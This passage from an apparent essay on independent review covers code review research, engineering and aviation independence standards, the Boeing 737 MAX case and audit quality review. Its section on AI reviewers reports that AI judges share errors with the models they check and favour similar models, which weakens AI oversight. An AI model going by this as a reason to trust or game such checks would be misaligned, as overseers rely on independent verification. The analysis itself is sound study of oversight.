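Peer review of code is closer to the valve firm's situation, and researchers have studied it for longer. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research by Mäntylä and Lassenius on industrial and student reviews, in which most of the defects found made code harder to understand or modify without affecting its visible behaviour. Such comments are useful because someone will need to change the valve program again. But a firm cannot judge a reviewer's catch rate for serious defects by counting his comments, because he could improve six variable names in the metric conversion and never question the 2,000.

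*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) offers a reason for the imbalance. A reviewer can often spot a confusing name from the changed lines alone, but to find a functional defect he has to understand the whole change and work out how the program will behave. For example, a line that multiplies tonnes by 2,000 looks tidy, and to see that it is wrong he needs to know which tonne the client means, which isn't specified in the code.

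Reviewers also find less when there is more to read. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. Nine factors distinguished the two groups. The best predictor was the number of directories the change touched, with reviewers more likely to miss the defect when there were more. Reviews that took longer were more likely to catch it. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) reports earlier findings that reviewers pay less attention to the later parts of a change and review large changes less effectively.

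This does not prove that splitting a large change would help. A change that touches 20 directories may be hard to review because the problem is hard, however the change is split. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) tested this with 28 professional developers and graduate students. Those who reviewed the work as several smaller, coherent changes raised fewer false alarms but found no more defects. With only 28 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase in defects found. Fewer false alarms would still save time, but the valve firm should not count on splitting changes to help reviewers find more defects.

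*First Come First Served* (2022) tested whether a file's position affects how it is reviewed. The experiment used a five-file change written from scratch so that no participant would know the code, with two defects planted in files of nearly equal length. A firm could run its own test by giving the same change to several reviewers in different file orders and with different time limits.

The Chromium study also suggests a risk in making the second reviewer as remote from the work as possible. Reviewers were more likely to catch a security defect if they had reviewed the same file before, and if they and the author had often reviewed each other's work. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* similarly cites a study by Thongtanunam and colleagues that found a strong relationship between the share of a module's reviewers who lacked expertise in it and the number of defects after release.

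Familiarity can therefore lower a reviewer's solo miss rate while raising his dependence on the author. For example, a stranger to the valve program might miss 60% of defects but have no dependence on the operator, so 7.2 of the 12 would escape. A colleague who knows the program might miss only 30% when working alone. If his dependence is moderate, 4.8 escape, and he is the better choice. If it is high, 7.8 escape, and the stranger is slightly better. The ideal reviewer knows the subject well and has had no part in the work under review.

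### Using an AI model to check

The people who know the subject have the least time, so many firms now have an AI model review the work first. The model can do a lot of the searching for problems, but it cannot replace the second reviewer as the person accountable for the decision. Its review adds less when its mistakes resemble those of the model that wrote the code.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. In one dataset, with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In the other, with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. A Google model and one from the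 company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not conditional miss rates. To use them, suppose a second model solves each problem afresh and a program flags any difference between the two answers. An error then escapes if the second model gives the same wrong answer. If the second model is wrong on half of the problems the first model got wrong, and 60% of those wrong answers match, 30% of the first model's errors go unflagged. In an engineering calculation, two models would almost never arrive at the same wrong number by chance. If both report a relief area of 1.22 square inches when the right answer is 1.35, they have probably both used the short ton.

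Using a second model from another company helps less than one might hope. In the 349-model dataset, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points and sharing an underlying architecture raised it by 7.6. Models that shared neither still agreed on errors often. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. In the 71-model dataset, a pair in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13 to 14 points more often, whereas sharing a developer added only about 2.

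Some of this agreement may come from faulty test questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, in a set of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested had answered incorrectly. On seven of them, at least 36 of the models gave the same "wrong" answer, and the paper traces such agreement to flaws in the test. A firm's own planted defects and reference answers may also be flawed, so if several good models all reject a reference answer in the same way, someone should check it.

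In most AI review, the model judges finished work rather than solving the problem itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. They measured each judge's similarity to each model by how much more the two agreed than independent models of the same accuracy would. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This could be partly because weaker models tend to differ more from a capable judge, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

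One pair of results from this experiment is particularly worrying for a firm that wants its model to check its own work. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from Alibaba, judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a model from Meta's Llama family to be right 67% of the time, but on a multiple-choice version of the test the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Earlier research had shown that models favour their own output, and Goel and colleagues found that replacing the judge with a different but similar model does not remove the problem.

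In a related result, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. They also underrated stronger models, because they could not recognise right answers to questions they would have got wrong. A firm that uses an old, cheap model to check a new one should therefore expect false alarms as well as misses.

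The models in these experiments are at least a year and a half old. Today's are much better and make fewer mistakes in total, which matters more to the firm than how alike the mistakes are. But both teams found that errors grew more alike as accuracy improved, so a firm that upgrades its models should not assume that two of them are now safe to use as a pair. Tan sensibly concludes that agreement between models is a signal, but that an organisation needs to find out how often it goes with correct work before relying on it.

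### What AI reviewers catch

AI reviewers find a lot that people miss. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a system the company runs on nearly all its own code changes. Several AI agents look for bugs in parallel, then try to confirm each one before reporting it. The share of changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% before Anthropic introduced the system to 54% after. The system reported problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 each, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

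One finding concerned a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The engineer later said they would not have caught it alone. At an outside company, the system found that a bug in older code next to the change under review was silently wiping stored encryption keys.

These figures come from the company that sells the product, and they measure how much the system reports, not the share of defects it catches. Nobody planted defects to see how many it would miss, and the number of comments doesn't measure how many of the new ones prevented a serious failure. The figures are therefore compatible with the finding in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* that AI-written reviews did not help expert developers find more serious problems. Anthropic says that many changes had been skimmed rather than read closely. An AI reviewer can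 easily improve on a skim, but it has less to offer an expert who is already reading carefully.

AI review therefore seems most useful where human review is weakest, on long changes and on changes that nobody would otherwise read closely. In Anthropic's system, it takes about 20 minutes on average, and people still decide whether to approve the change. The second reviewer should make his own assessment before he sees the AI's report. Reading a clean report first could bias him, just as hearing the name of a drug from a colleague could bias a nurse who is about to check it. In *DOCUEVAL*, Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025) describe a document evaluation tool that requires reviewers to finish their own assessment before they see the AI's, then shows the two side by side and highlights the differences. They demonstrated the tool on one academic paper and did not measure whether this order catches more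 errors.

### Changing the context, the model or the method

A firm cannot tell what to change from a single level of dependence, such as "high". The NRC has since developed a model that examines causes in more detail. Analysts using it ask how the first failure changes the situation in which the next person acts, and which kinds of failure that makes more likely. A firm can ask the same questions about its reviewers, human or AI.

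Swain and Guttmann's handbook gives the example of a person checking a tax return. If he adds a column of figures from top to bottom and immediately repeats it the same way, Swain and Guttmann assume high dependence between the two attempts. If he adds from bottom to top the second time, they assume low dependence, because he may still misread the same badly written 3 as an 8. If he waits 24 hours and starts again without looking at his earlier work, they treat the arithmetic as independent. But if he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form, he will probably misunderstand it again the next day, so dependence is still high or complete for that error.

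| What changes | Shared errors it can remove | Shared errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | Assumptions made during the task, and the pull of an answer already seen | Beliefs the checker already held |
| Different model or person | Mistakes peculiar to one model's training or one person's experience | Mistakes common to the sources both learned from |
| Different method | Mistakes that one way of working tends to hide | Wrong inputs and a wrong requirement |

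A *fresh context* means that the checker starts from the original request, without the conversation that produced the work. A colleague who reads only the client's e-mail is not influenced by the operator's focus on kilograms or the model's earlier messages. The same is true of a new session with the same AI model, which makes this the easiest of the three changes. But if the model tends to read "tonne" as 2,000 pounds, the new session may well do so again.

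A different model may not have that habit. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that switching to another developer's model brings a real but small gain, so the valve firm might do better to change the person. An engineer who trained in Rotterdam would probably notice the 2,000 at once, whereas a second engineer from the same Texan plant might not. The handbook's advice on similar training supports this. In engineering, though, people from different countries often learned from the same textbooks and use the same reference tables.

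A *different method* can expose a mistake that everyone involved would make when reading the code. The reviewer could run the comparison that the operator never thought of, between one tonne and 1,000 kilograms per hour. He would only need to know that the two flows are equal to find the fault, even if he didn't suspect the conversion factor. Yang and Park's simulator data weakly support this, since the estimated dependence was about 40 points lower when two consecutive actions were different types of task. However, pairs that involved different kinds of thinking showed more dependence, perhaps because the operator was doing one job in two stages, such as a diagnosis followed by the action it called for.

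Of the three, a different method is usually the most worthwhile for checking a calculation, because its result depends least on the checker's vigilance. For a question of judgement, such as which events could overpressure a vessel, there may be no second method. The firm then has to rely on a fresh context and a different person, who should start from the client's own words instead of the specification.

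## Who counts as independent in safety-critical engineering

A firm that wants someone else to check its work must decide how independent that person should be. A colleague at the next desk, an engineer in another department and an inspector from another company are all independent in some sense. Safety-critical industries have written rules about this, and those in the European code for structures match the three tiers almost exactly.

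### Three tiers in the European structural code

EN 1990 is the first of the Eurocodes, the European standards for designing buildings and other structures. Its first edition, published in Britain as BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural design* (2002), includes an annex that sorts structures by the consequences of failure and recommends a minimum check for each class.

| Consequences of failure | Examples | Who checks the design | 50-year reliability target (β) | Matching chance of failure |
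|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Greenhouses, farm storage buildings | The person who prepared it | 3.3 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Medium | Homes, offices | People other than those originally responsible | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 |
| High | Grandstands, concert halls | A different organisation | 4.3 | 1 in 117,000 |

The reliability target β measures how far a structure is from failing, allowing for uncertainty about its strength and its loads. Suppose a beam's strength exceeds its load by 38 kilonewtons on average, and this margin has a standard deviation of 10 kilonewtons. The beam fails if the margin drops below zero, which is 3.8 standard deviations below the average, so β is 3.8. If the margin follows a normal distribution, the chance of failure is

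*P* = Φ(−β),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For β = 3.8, this gives about 0.00007, or 1 in 14,000 over 50 years.

That figure covers unusually heavy snow and unusually weak steel, but not an engineer who omits the snow load from the design. BSI warns that the real frequency of failure depends significantly on human error, which the calculation leaves out, so the probabilities are notional values for comparing designs. The annex relies on checking and inspection to deal with gross errors.

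A stricter reliability target cannot replace checking for design mistakes. Suppose such mistakes cause one office building in 5,000 to collapse within 50 years. That is 20 collapses per 100,000 buildings, on top of the 7 that the target allows. Raising the target from 3.8 to 4.3 would prevent about 6 of these 27 collapses, while a check that caught half of the design mistakes would prevent 10.

The annex allows designers to increase the loads by 10% for the highest class, but notes that its other measures, including checking, are normally preferable. An extra 10% would almost have offset the error from the valve program's short ton, but it would do little for a vessel whose worst case nobody had listed.

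The level of checking also need not follow the strength of the structure. A lighting mast can have the lowest reliability target for economic reasons and still get a stricter check. Designers can put a single critical member in a higher class than the rest of the building.

### What the second edition changed

The European standards committee approved a second edition in January 2023. BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026), the British version with its first amendment, keeps the first-generation Eurocodes applicable in the UK until 30 March 2028, unless an authority or project specifies otherwise.

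Formichi (2025), writing as chair of the committee responsible for EN 1990, describes the main changes to the standard in *The Second Generation Eurocodes*. The new edition adds a consequence class at each end of the scale, CC0 and CC4, and an annex on the quality and checking of designs. It also states in its main text that it makes no allowance for gross human errors. UNI's *Scope of FprEN 1990* lists the assumptions behind the design rules, including qualified designers and adequate supervision, and refers readers to the annex for ways to meet them.

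The drafters also changed how the annex describes the checker. NSAI's *Eurocode Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2020), a draft that the Irish standards body issued for comment, keeps self-checking as the lowest level but calls the two stricter levels "normal independent checking" and "extended independent checking", and lets each country define both terms. The old wording at least made clear that the top level required a check by another organisation. Under the draft wording, a client learns little from being told that a checker is independent unless the firm also says whose definition it is using.

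The draft makes two other improvements. Self-checking applies to every design, so a stricter check adds to the designer's own check instead of replacing it. The draft also suggests separate calculations, where appropriate, as an alternative to reviewing the designer's.

### Checking a bridge without the designer's calculations

British highway engineers have turned that suggestion into a rule. In the early 1970s, structures failed during construction in Australia, Wales, Germany and Austria. After an official inquiry, the UK transport ministry began requiring a certificate that someone had independently checked each design and its computations. The ministry would examine the design criteria and methods, but not the computations.

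The current procedure descends from that decision. National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), known as CG 300, sorts structures into four categories. The February 2025 version, which National Highways has since replaced, sets them out as follows:

| Category | Typical structure | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Single span under 5 metres | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
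| 1 | Simple single span of 5 to 20 metres | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
| 2 | Anything not in another category | A separate team, which may belong to the same organisation |
| 3 | Span over 50 metres, movable bridge, or novel design | A team from a separate organisation |

Categories 0 and 1 are open only to designs that comply fully with the highway standards. The approval authority can move a structure to a higher or lower category. For category 3, the designer proposes the checking organisation, and the authority decides whether that organisation has the experience and competence to do the job.

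National Highways requires the checker to build separate analytical models and forbids the checker and designer from exchanging calculation sheets "or similar analytical work". The rule has no exemption for the lighter categories, so even a colleague checking a small culvert should do their own calculations. The checker is also responsible for the accuracy of any computer program used in the check and for whether it suits the problem.

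The rule allows the two sides to consult each other as they work to make sure their results are comparable, and they need not use the same method of analysis. Consultation is practical because two teams that have assumed different traffic loads need to find out early. But a checker who hears the designer's answer first is in much the same position as the nurses in Westbrook's study who heard the name of the drug. It would be safer for each side to write down its result before they talk.

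A designer and a checker who calculate separately still share some assumptions. Before detailed design begins, both sign an "approval in principle", which fixes the criteria and methods. The checker can object at that stage, and must report any change that later seems necessary. Apart from this, both work from the same document, so the check is much better at verification than at validation.

If the designer and checker cannot settle a disagreement, they must notify the authority immediately. This lets the checker escalate a finding that the designer does not want to accept.

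### Persons, departments and organisations

Standards for electronics and software also grade independence, but they don't all measure the same thing.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. The level determines who may assess whether the system is safe. SIL 1 requires only an *independent person*, someone who took no part in the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it. SIL 2 allows either an independent person or a separate department, SIL 3 allows either a separate department or an *independent organisation*, and SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the standard favours the stricter option when the developers have little experience of similar designs, the design is unusually complex, or the technology is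 new.

In IEC 61508, an "independent organisation" must be separate in its management and other resources, but it can be part of the same company. A large manufacturer can therefore meet the independence requirement for SIL 4 with an internal assessment. A small firm may need to hire outsiders to get even an independent department.

ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles and rates hazards by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, the most severe. It defines its grades of independence by reporting line. At grade I1, the reviewer must be someone other than the author. At I2, the reviewer must not report to the same direct superior as the author, and at I3 the reviewer must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product. The final safety assessment needs I2 for ASIL C and I3 for ASIL D.

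The review of the hazard analysis is the only one for which ISO 26262 requires I3 whatever the rating. That analysis sets the ASIL, which determines how much checking everything else gets. Without this rule, a team could reduce the independence of its own reviewers by rating a hazard too low.

DO-178C, which covers airborne software, requires independence for individual tasks. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Independence is required for 30 of the 71 objectives at level A, but only two of the 26 at level D. For verification, it means that someone other than the developer does the checking, or that a tool does an equivalent job. A colleague on the same team can qualify. Under the standard, the person who writes test cases based on the most detailed requirements should not be the person who wrote the code,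 a separation that matters a great deal for AI-written code.

IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation, divides independence into three parts. *Technical* independence means that the checkers took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools where they can. *Managerial* independence means that they choose what to examine and how, and can report their findings without the developers' permission. *Financial* independence means that the developers don't control the checkers' budget, so they can't end an investigation by cutting its funds.

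The next table compares the strictest arrangement under each set of rules.

| Rules | Who checks | Reporting line | Money | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 1990 (2002), highest class | A different organisation | No separate rule | No rule | No rule |
| CG 300, category 3 | A separate organisation that the authority accepts | Unresolved disputes go to the authority | No rule | Separate models, no exchange of calculations |
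| IEC 61508, SIL 4 | An independent organisation, possibly in the same company | Separate management | Separate resources | No rule on separate calculations |
| ISO 26262, grade I3 | Someone outside the author's department | Separate management and release authority | Separate resources | No rule on separate calculations |
| DO-178C, level A | Someone other than the developer, or a tool | Quality assurance staff can ensure corrections | No rule | Different authors for code and some tests |
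| IEEE 1012, full independence | People with no part in development | Separate from the developers' management | A budget the developers do not control | Own view of the problem, and own tools where possible |

Most of these rules constrain who the checker is more than how the checker works. A separate employer or budget protects a reviewer who wants to report a fault, but does much less to help one who misses the fault because he made the same assumption as the author. Only CG 300 and IEEE 1012 address shared assumptions directly, by calling for a separate analysis or a separate understanding of the problem.

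A strict grade of independence does not guarantee a competent check. Before a Florida footbridge collapsed in 2018, a reviewer from a separate firm had checked the design and missed the error.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a single faulty sensor set off MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

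The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American airliners, but the law allows it to delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's staff. About 1,500 Boeing employees were authorised to act for the FAA, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them. These delegates had a duty to the FAA, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers.

On paper, this arrangement could satisfy several of the definitions above. A delegate who had not designed a system was a "different person" under EN 1990 and could count as an independent person, or even part of an independent department, under IEC 61508. The arrangement would not meet IEEE 1012's requirements for managerial and financial independence. Auditors, who classify threats to independence, would recognise the delegates' position as one.

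The US House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) documents what happened under that arrangement. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Neither Boeing nor the delegates who knew of the result told the FAA. In a 2016 survey of the delegates, 39% of respondents said they perceived potential undue pressure.

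The delegates had a conflict of interest, and the FAA's own engineers did not know enough about MCAS. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far the software could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, had similarly found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and had been too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate.

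The regulator was a separate organisation with its own budget and the legal power to refuse approval, so it would have passed almost any test of independence. But its independence did not help with a hazard it had not been properly told about. An outside evaluator also needs information, which a firm can easily withhold while leaving the evaluator independent.

Boeing also rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had not reproduced the sensor failure, which would also have set off several other cockpit alerts. ISO 26262 requires its strictest grade of independence for this kind of hazard rating, however low the rating is. If the only people who question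 a low rating work for the project that benefits from it, the later checks may all be too light.

### The case for delegation

The FAA had practical reasons to delegate certification work. In March 2019, its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate committee that doing all of it in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The agency was defending its own system when it gave that estimate, but even far fewer people would be hard to recruit, because those who understand a new flight-control system best usually work for the company building it. An inspector who has never worked on such a system may be independent but not know what to ask.

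A special committee appointed by the US transport secretary took this side in January 2020. It concluded that the delegation system was effective and that the FAA should keep improving it instead of replacing it. Congress also kept delegation when it reformed certification later that year, but it required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and prohibited them from interfering with delegates. The law also requires the FAA to review the assumptions about how people will respond before it delegates findings on a critical design feature.

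The shortage of staff is a good argument for delegating the checking, but a weaker one for delegating it to the company that did the design. The UK highway authorities do not check calculations either. For the hardest bridges, a second engineering firm does the checking, and the authorities decide who is competent to do it. Aviation cannot easily copy this because, while many firms can analyse a bridge, very few can assess an airliner's flight controls, and some of those are Boeing's competitors.

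The valve firm's situation is closer to the bridge designers', since many engineers outside the firm can size a relief valve. Its own staff could check most changes, and an outsider could review the list of changes the firm considers low-risk. This review would take little time and would cover the decision that determines how much checking the rest of the work gets.

### Reviewers who share a model, a prompt or a test suite

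These standards were written mostly with people in mind. Suppose the valve program's second reviewer works for another company, reports to nobody at the valve firm and has his own budget. He opens the same AI model that wrote the code, pastes in the operator's prompt and asks whether the program is correct. He then runs the operator's tests, which all pass. He is fully independent by the first three columns of the table, yet he may be repeating the operator's check almost exactly.

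It helps to take the three things he shares one at a time, because the standards treat them differently.

The answer is clearest for the test suite. Under DO-178C, whoever writes the code should not also write the tests for its detailed requirements, and in the valve program one model wrote both. Rerunning those tests confirms that they pass but cannot reveal that the test for tonnes is faulty. Technical independence under IEEE 1012 also calls for checkers to do their own tests and analysis. The reviewer should therefore treat the operator's tests as part of the work under review and write at least a few himself.

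DO-178C leaves a loophole, however. If one engineer asks a model for the code and another asks the same model for the tests, they satisfy the rule's wording because two different people have done the two jobs, but they may not satisfy its purpose.

The reviewer should write his own prompt from the client's request, because the operator's prompt carries her understanding of the problem. If she wrote "tons" where the client wrote "tonnes", anyone who reuses her prompt will also work from the wrong unit. Reusing it conflicts with IEEE 1012, which requires checkers to form their own understanding. CG 300 supports the same conclusion for calculations. It bars the two sides from exchanging "similar analytical work", and a prompt that lays out the method of analysis is hard to distinguish from that. EN 1990 does not address this question.

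It is less certain that two engineers who use the same model in separate sessions count as independent. Engineers have always shared tools, and no structural code requires the designer and the checker to use different analysis software. CG 300 makes the checker responsible for the accuracy of whatever program they use, but doesn't require it to be different from the designer's. IEEE 1012 goes further when both sides use the same tool. It calls for the checkers to test that tool for errors that could hide errors in the product, unless it is an off-the-shelf tool with a long history of use.

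A compiler that thousands of companies have used for ten years fits that exception well, but an AI model that its developer replaces every few months does not, particularly if the firm has never used it for this kind of calculation. The sensible reading of IEEE 1012 lets the reviewer use the same model as the author only after someone has measured how often it misses planted defects of the relevant kind in its own work. Without that evidence, the reviewer should count the model's approval as part of the author's check.

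IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 do not clearly settle whether two reviewers who rely on the same AI model count as independent. Both require separate "resources" at their strictest grades, and someone could argue that a shared model is a shared resource. But the word appears alongside management and is about control of the work, so it would be a stretch to read it as a ban on using the same supplier. Both standards also have rules on the reliability of software tools, but these cover whether a tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one, not whether reviewers who share the tool are independent.

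DO-178C allows a tool to take the place of an independent human verifier. If nobody verifies the tool's output, the developer has to *qualify* the tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for that use. Qualifying a language model as the second reviewer would be hard, because its answers can change with the wording of a question. If a person does verify the output, that person is the independent reviewer and the model is only helping.

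BSI's *New Work Item Proposal EN 1990-1:2023/prA2* describes a planned amendment to the structural code that would cover designs relying on numerical methods and include a common framework for validating and verifying them. The growing use of advanced numerical analysis prompted the proposal, which does not mention AI.

Until the standards account for AI use, a firm can extend their grades of independence itself. Alongside the reviewer's name, employer and manager, the review record can list the model and version he used, where his prompt came from, who or what wrote his tests, and which reference tables he relied on. For the valve program, the client would learn far more from an entry such as "outside firm, same model, operator's prompt, operator's tests" than from the word "independent".

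## Who counts as independent in auditing

Engineering standards grade independence mostly by employer and reporting line. Those grades can miss cases where a senior, well-informed reviewer made some of the decisions under review a few years earlier. Auditing rules address this problem in more detail.

An audit checks whether a company's accounts are free of serious misstatements. The audit of a listed company has four layers. An engagement team gathers the evidence by testing transactions, reading contracts and questioning managers. The engagement partner directs the team and is responsible for its conclusions. Before the firm releases its report, an *engagement quality reviewer* from outside the team evaluates the most important judgements. Afterwards, a regulator may inspect the audit.

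The team and partner correspond to the primary operator, the quality reviewer to the second reviewer, and the regulator to external evaluation. But the regulator inspects the audit after investors have started to rely on the report, so the inspection can only improve later audits.

### The engagement quality reviewer

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of American listed companies, and the PCAOB's *AS 1220* governs quality reviews there. The international equivalent is ISQM 2, the IAASB's *International Standard on Quality Management 2*. (The IAASB is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board.)

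| | AS 1220 | ISQM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may review | A partner or equivalent in the firm, or an outsider, with the competence to lead the audit | Anyone outside the team, in the firm or not, with enough competence, time and authority |
| Cooling-off period | Nobody who led either of the two preceding audits (some small firms are exempt) | At least two years after leading the audit |
| What the reviewer examines | Significant judgements about planning, major risks and errors found, plus the firm's independence from the client | The basis for significant judgements, whether the records support the conclusions, and whether the conclusions are appropriate |
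| If the reviewer objects | The client may not use the report without the reviewer's approval | The reviewer tells the partner, then a designated person in the firm; the partner may not date the report until the review is complete |

ISQM 2 explains the cooling-off period by noting that the same judgements tend to come up every year, so a former partner would often be reviewing his own earlier decisions. For AI-assisted work, a fixed period may be the wrong rule. An engineer at the valve firm might write its standard prompt for unit conversions, move to another team, and come back three years later as a reviewer. If operators still use his prompt, he is still checking his own judgement, so the bar on his reviewing should last as long as the prompt is in use.

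Quality reviewers talk to the audit team and read its documents. They do not have to gather evidence, and under ISQM 2 they are not expected to establish that the whole audit followed the rules, so one senior person can cover a very large audit. The drawback is that the reviewer hears the team's reasoning first, whereas the checker of a large British bridge has to build a separate model. ISQM 2 acknowledges part of this danger, warning that when and how much the reviewer discusses a judgement with the team can threaten the reviewer's objectivity. It tells firms to avoid situations in which the reviewer seems to be making decisions for the team.

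This kind of review works best on decisions the team knows it made. If the valve program's operator had listed the definition of a tonne among her judgements, a quality reviewer would have asked her to justify it. She didn't list it because she never noticed there was a choice. The standards give reviewers some room to look further. AS 1220 has them consider significant risks they identify themselves, and ISQM 2 mentions judgements that a reviewer would have expected the team to make. An engineering reviewer could start by writing down the decisions he would expect in a metric conversion before he reads the operator's.

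A quality reviewer can stop a report but cannot rewrite it. Under AS 1220, the reviewer must withhold approval if he knows of a *significant engagement deficiency*. Such a deficiency exists when the team gathered too little evidence, reached the wrong overall conclusion or prepared an unsuitable report, or when the firm is not independent of its client. The partner remains responsible for the audit. Neither standard specifies whose view prevails if the partner and reviewer disagree, so the firm needs its own procedure for settling disagreements.

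A veto does little good if the reviewer is afraid to use it. ISQM 2 warns that a reviewer may have less authority if he reports to the partner, if the partner sets his pay, or if the firm's culture respects only senior people. Similarly, a second reviewer may hesitate to block a change if the operator is also his manager.

### Five threats to independence

The ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) sorts threats to an accountant's judgement into five categories, each of which has a close equivalent in AI-assisted engineering.

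| Threat | Meaning in the code | Engineering equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest inappropriately influences judgement | The reviewer's bonus depends on releasing the AI-written change this quarter |
| Self-review | The accountant does not properly evaluate earlier work by himself or a colleague, and relies on it | The reviewer wrote the prompts, or the tests, behind the output he is checking |
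| Advocacy | The accountant promotes a client's or employer's position so far that objectivity suffers | The reviewer persuaded the firm to buy the AI tool and presents its results to clients |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the accountant too sympathetic or too accepting | The reviewer has used the model daily for a year, has seen no serious error, and now skims |
| Intimidation | Actual or perceived pressure deters the accountant from acting objectively | The reviewer reports to the manager who promised the client a delivery date |

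One situation can create several threats. The pay of Boeing's delegates on the 737 MAX was a self-interest threat, and the pressure many of them perceived was an intimidation threat.

Reciprocal review can threaten independence, which is easy to overlook because the arrangement seems fair. ICAEW's *Objectivity of an engagement quality reviewer* (2025), guidance from a British accountancy body, gives the example of two partners who each review the other's audit. Both have an interest in being lenient. Engineers who routinely approve each other's AI-written changes are in the same position, even if neither has asked the other for a favour.

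AI complicates the self-review threat most. The code's definition covers work by another individual in the same firm, but an AI model is not an individual, so a literal reading doesn't cover a reviewer who asks a model to check what the same model wrote. The code addresses technology separately, listing automation bias among the biases that can affect professional judgement and undue reliance on technology among the things that can compromise objectivity. An engineering firm would do better to treat using the same model for writing and checking as a self-review threat, because it would then have to address that threat.

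IESBA allows an accountant three responses to a threat that is too serious to accept: removing the circumstance that causes it, applying a safeguard that reduces it, or declining the work. Changing who the reviewer reports to may remove an intimidation threat, and a cooling-off period is a safeguard against self-review. If the reviewer wrote the prompts, the simplest response is to give the review to someone else.

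The accountant decides whether a threat is acceptable by asking what a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude from all the facts. The third party's view matters because IESBA requires *independence in appearance* as well as *independence of mind*. Even if a reviewer is right that his bonus did not influence him, the client cannot check.

### What inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects the largest American audit firms every year and publishes the results. The most widely quoted figure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had not obtained enough appropriate evidence to support its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates:

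| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% | 256 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |

Under AS 1220, all these audits should already have passed a quality reviewer as well as a partner. The reviewer may not approve an audit that he knows lacks sufficient evidence, which is the fault these figures measure. Unless the inspectors were wrong, each deficient audit is therefore a defect that escaped both internal layers. In 2023, inspectors found this fault in about a quarter of the Big Four audits they inspected and in 25 of the 29 at BDO.

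Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found this kind of deficiency in 46% of audits in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before.

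These figures probably overstate how common bad audits are, because the PCAOB selects audits largely by risk. The PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte that a deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean the accounts are wrong. Similarly, a relief valve may be the right size even if nobody properly checked the calculation.

Inspection results cannot show the quality reviewers' catch rate either. Inspectors would find 8% of audits deficient if 16% were deficient before review and the reviewers caught half of those, or if just under 9% were deficient and the reviewers caught a tenth. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to record what the reviewers sent back.

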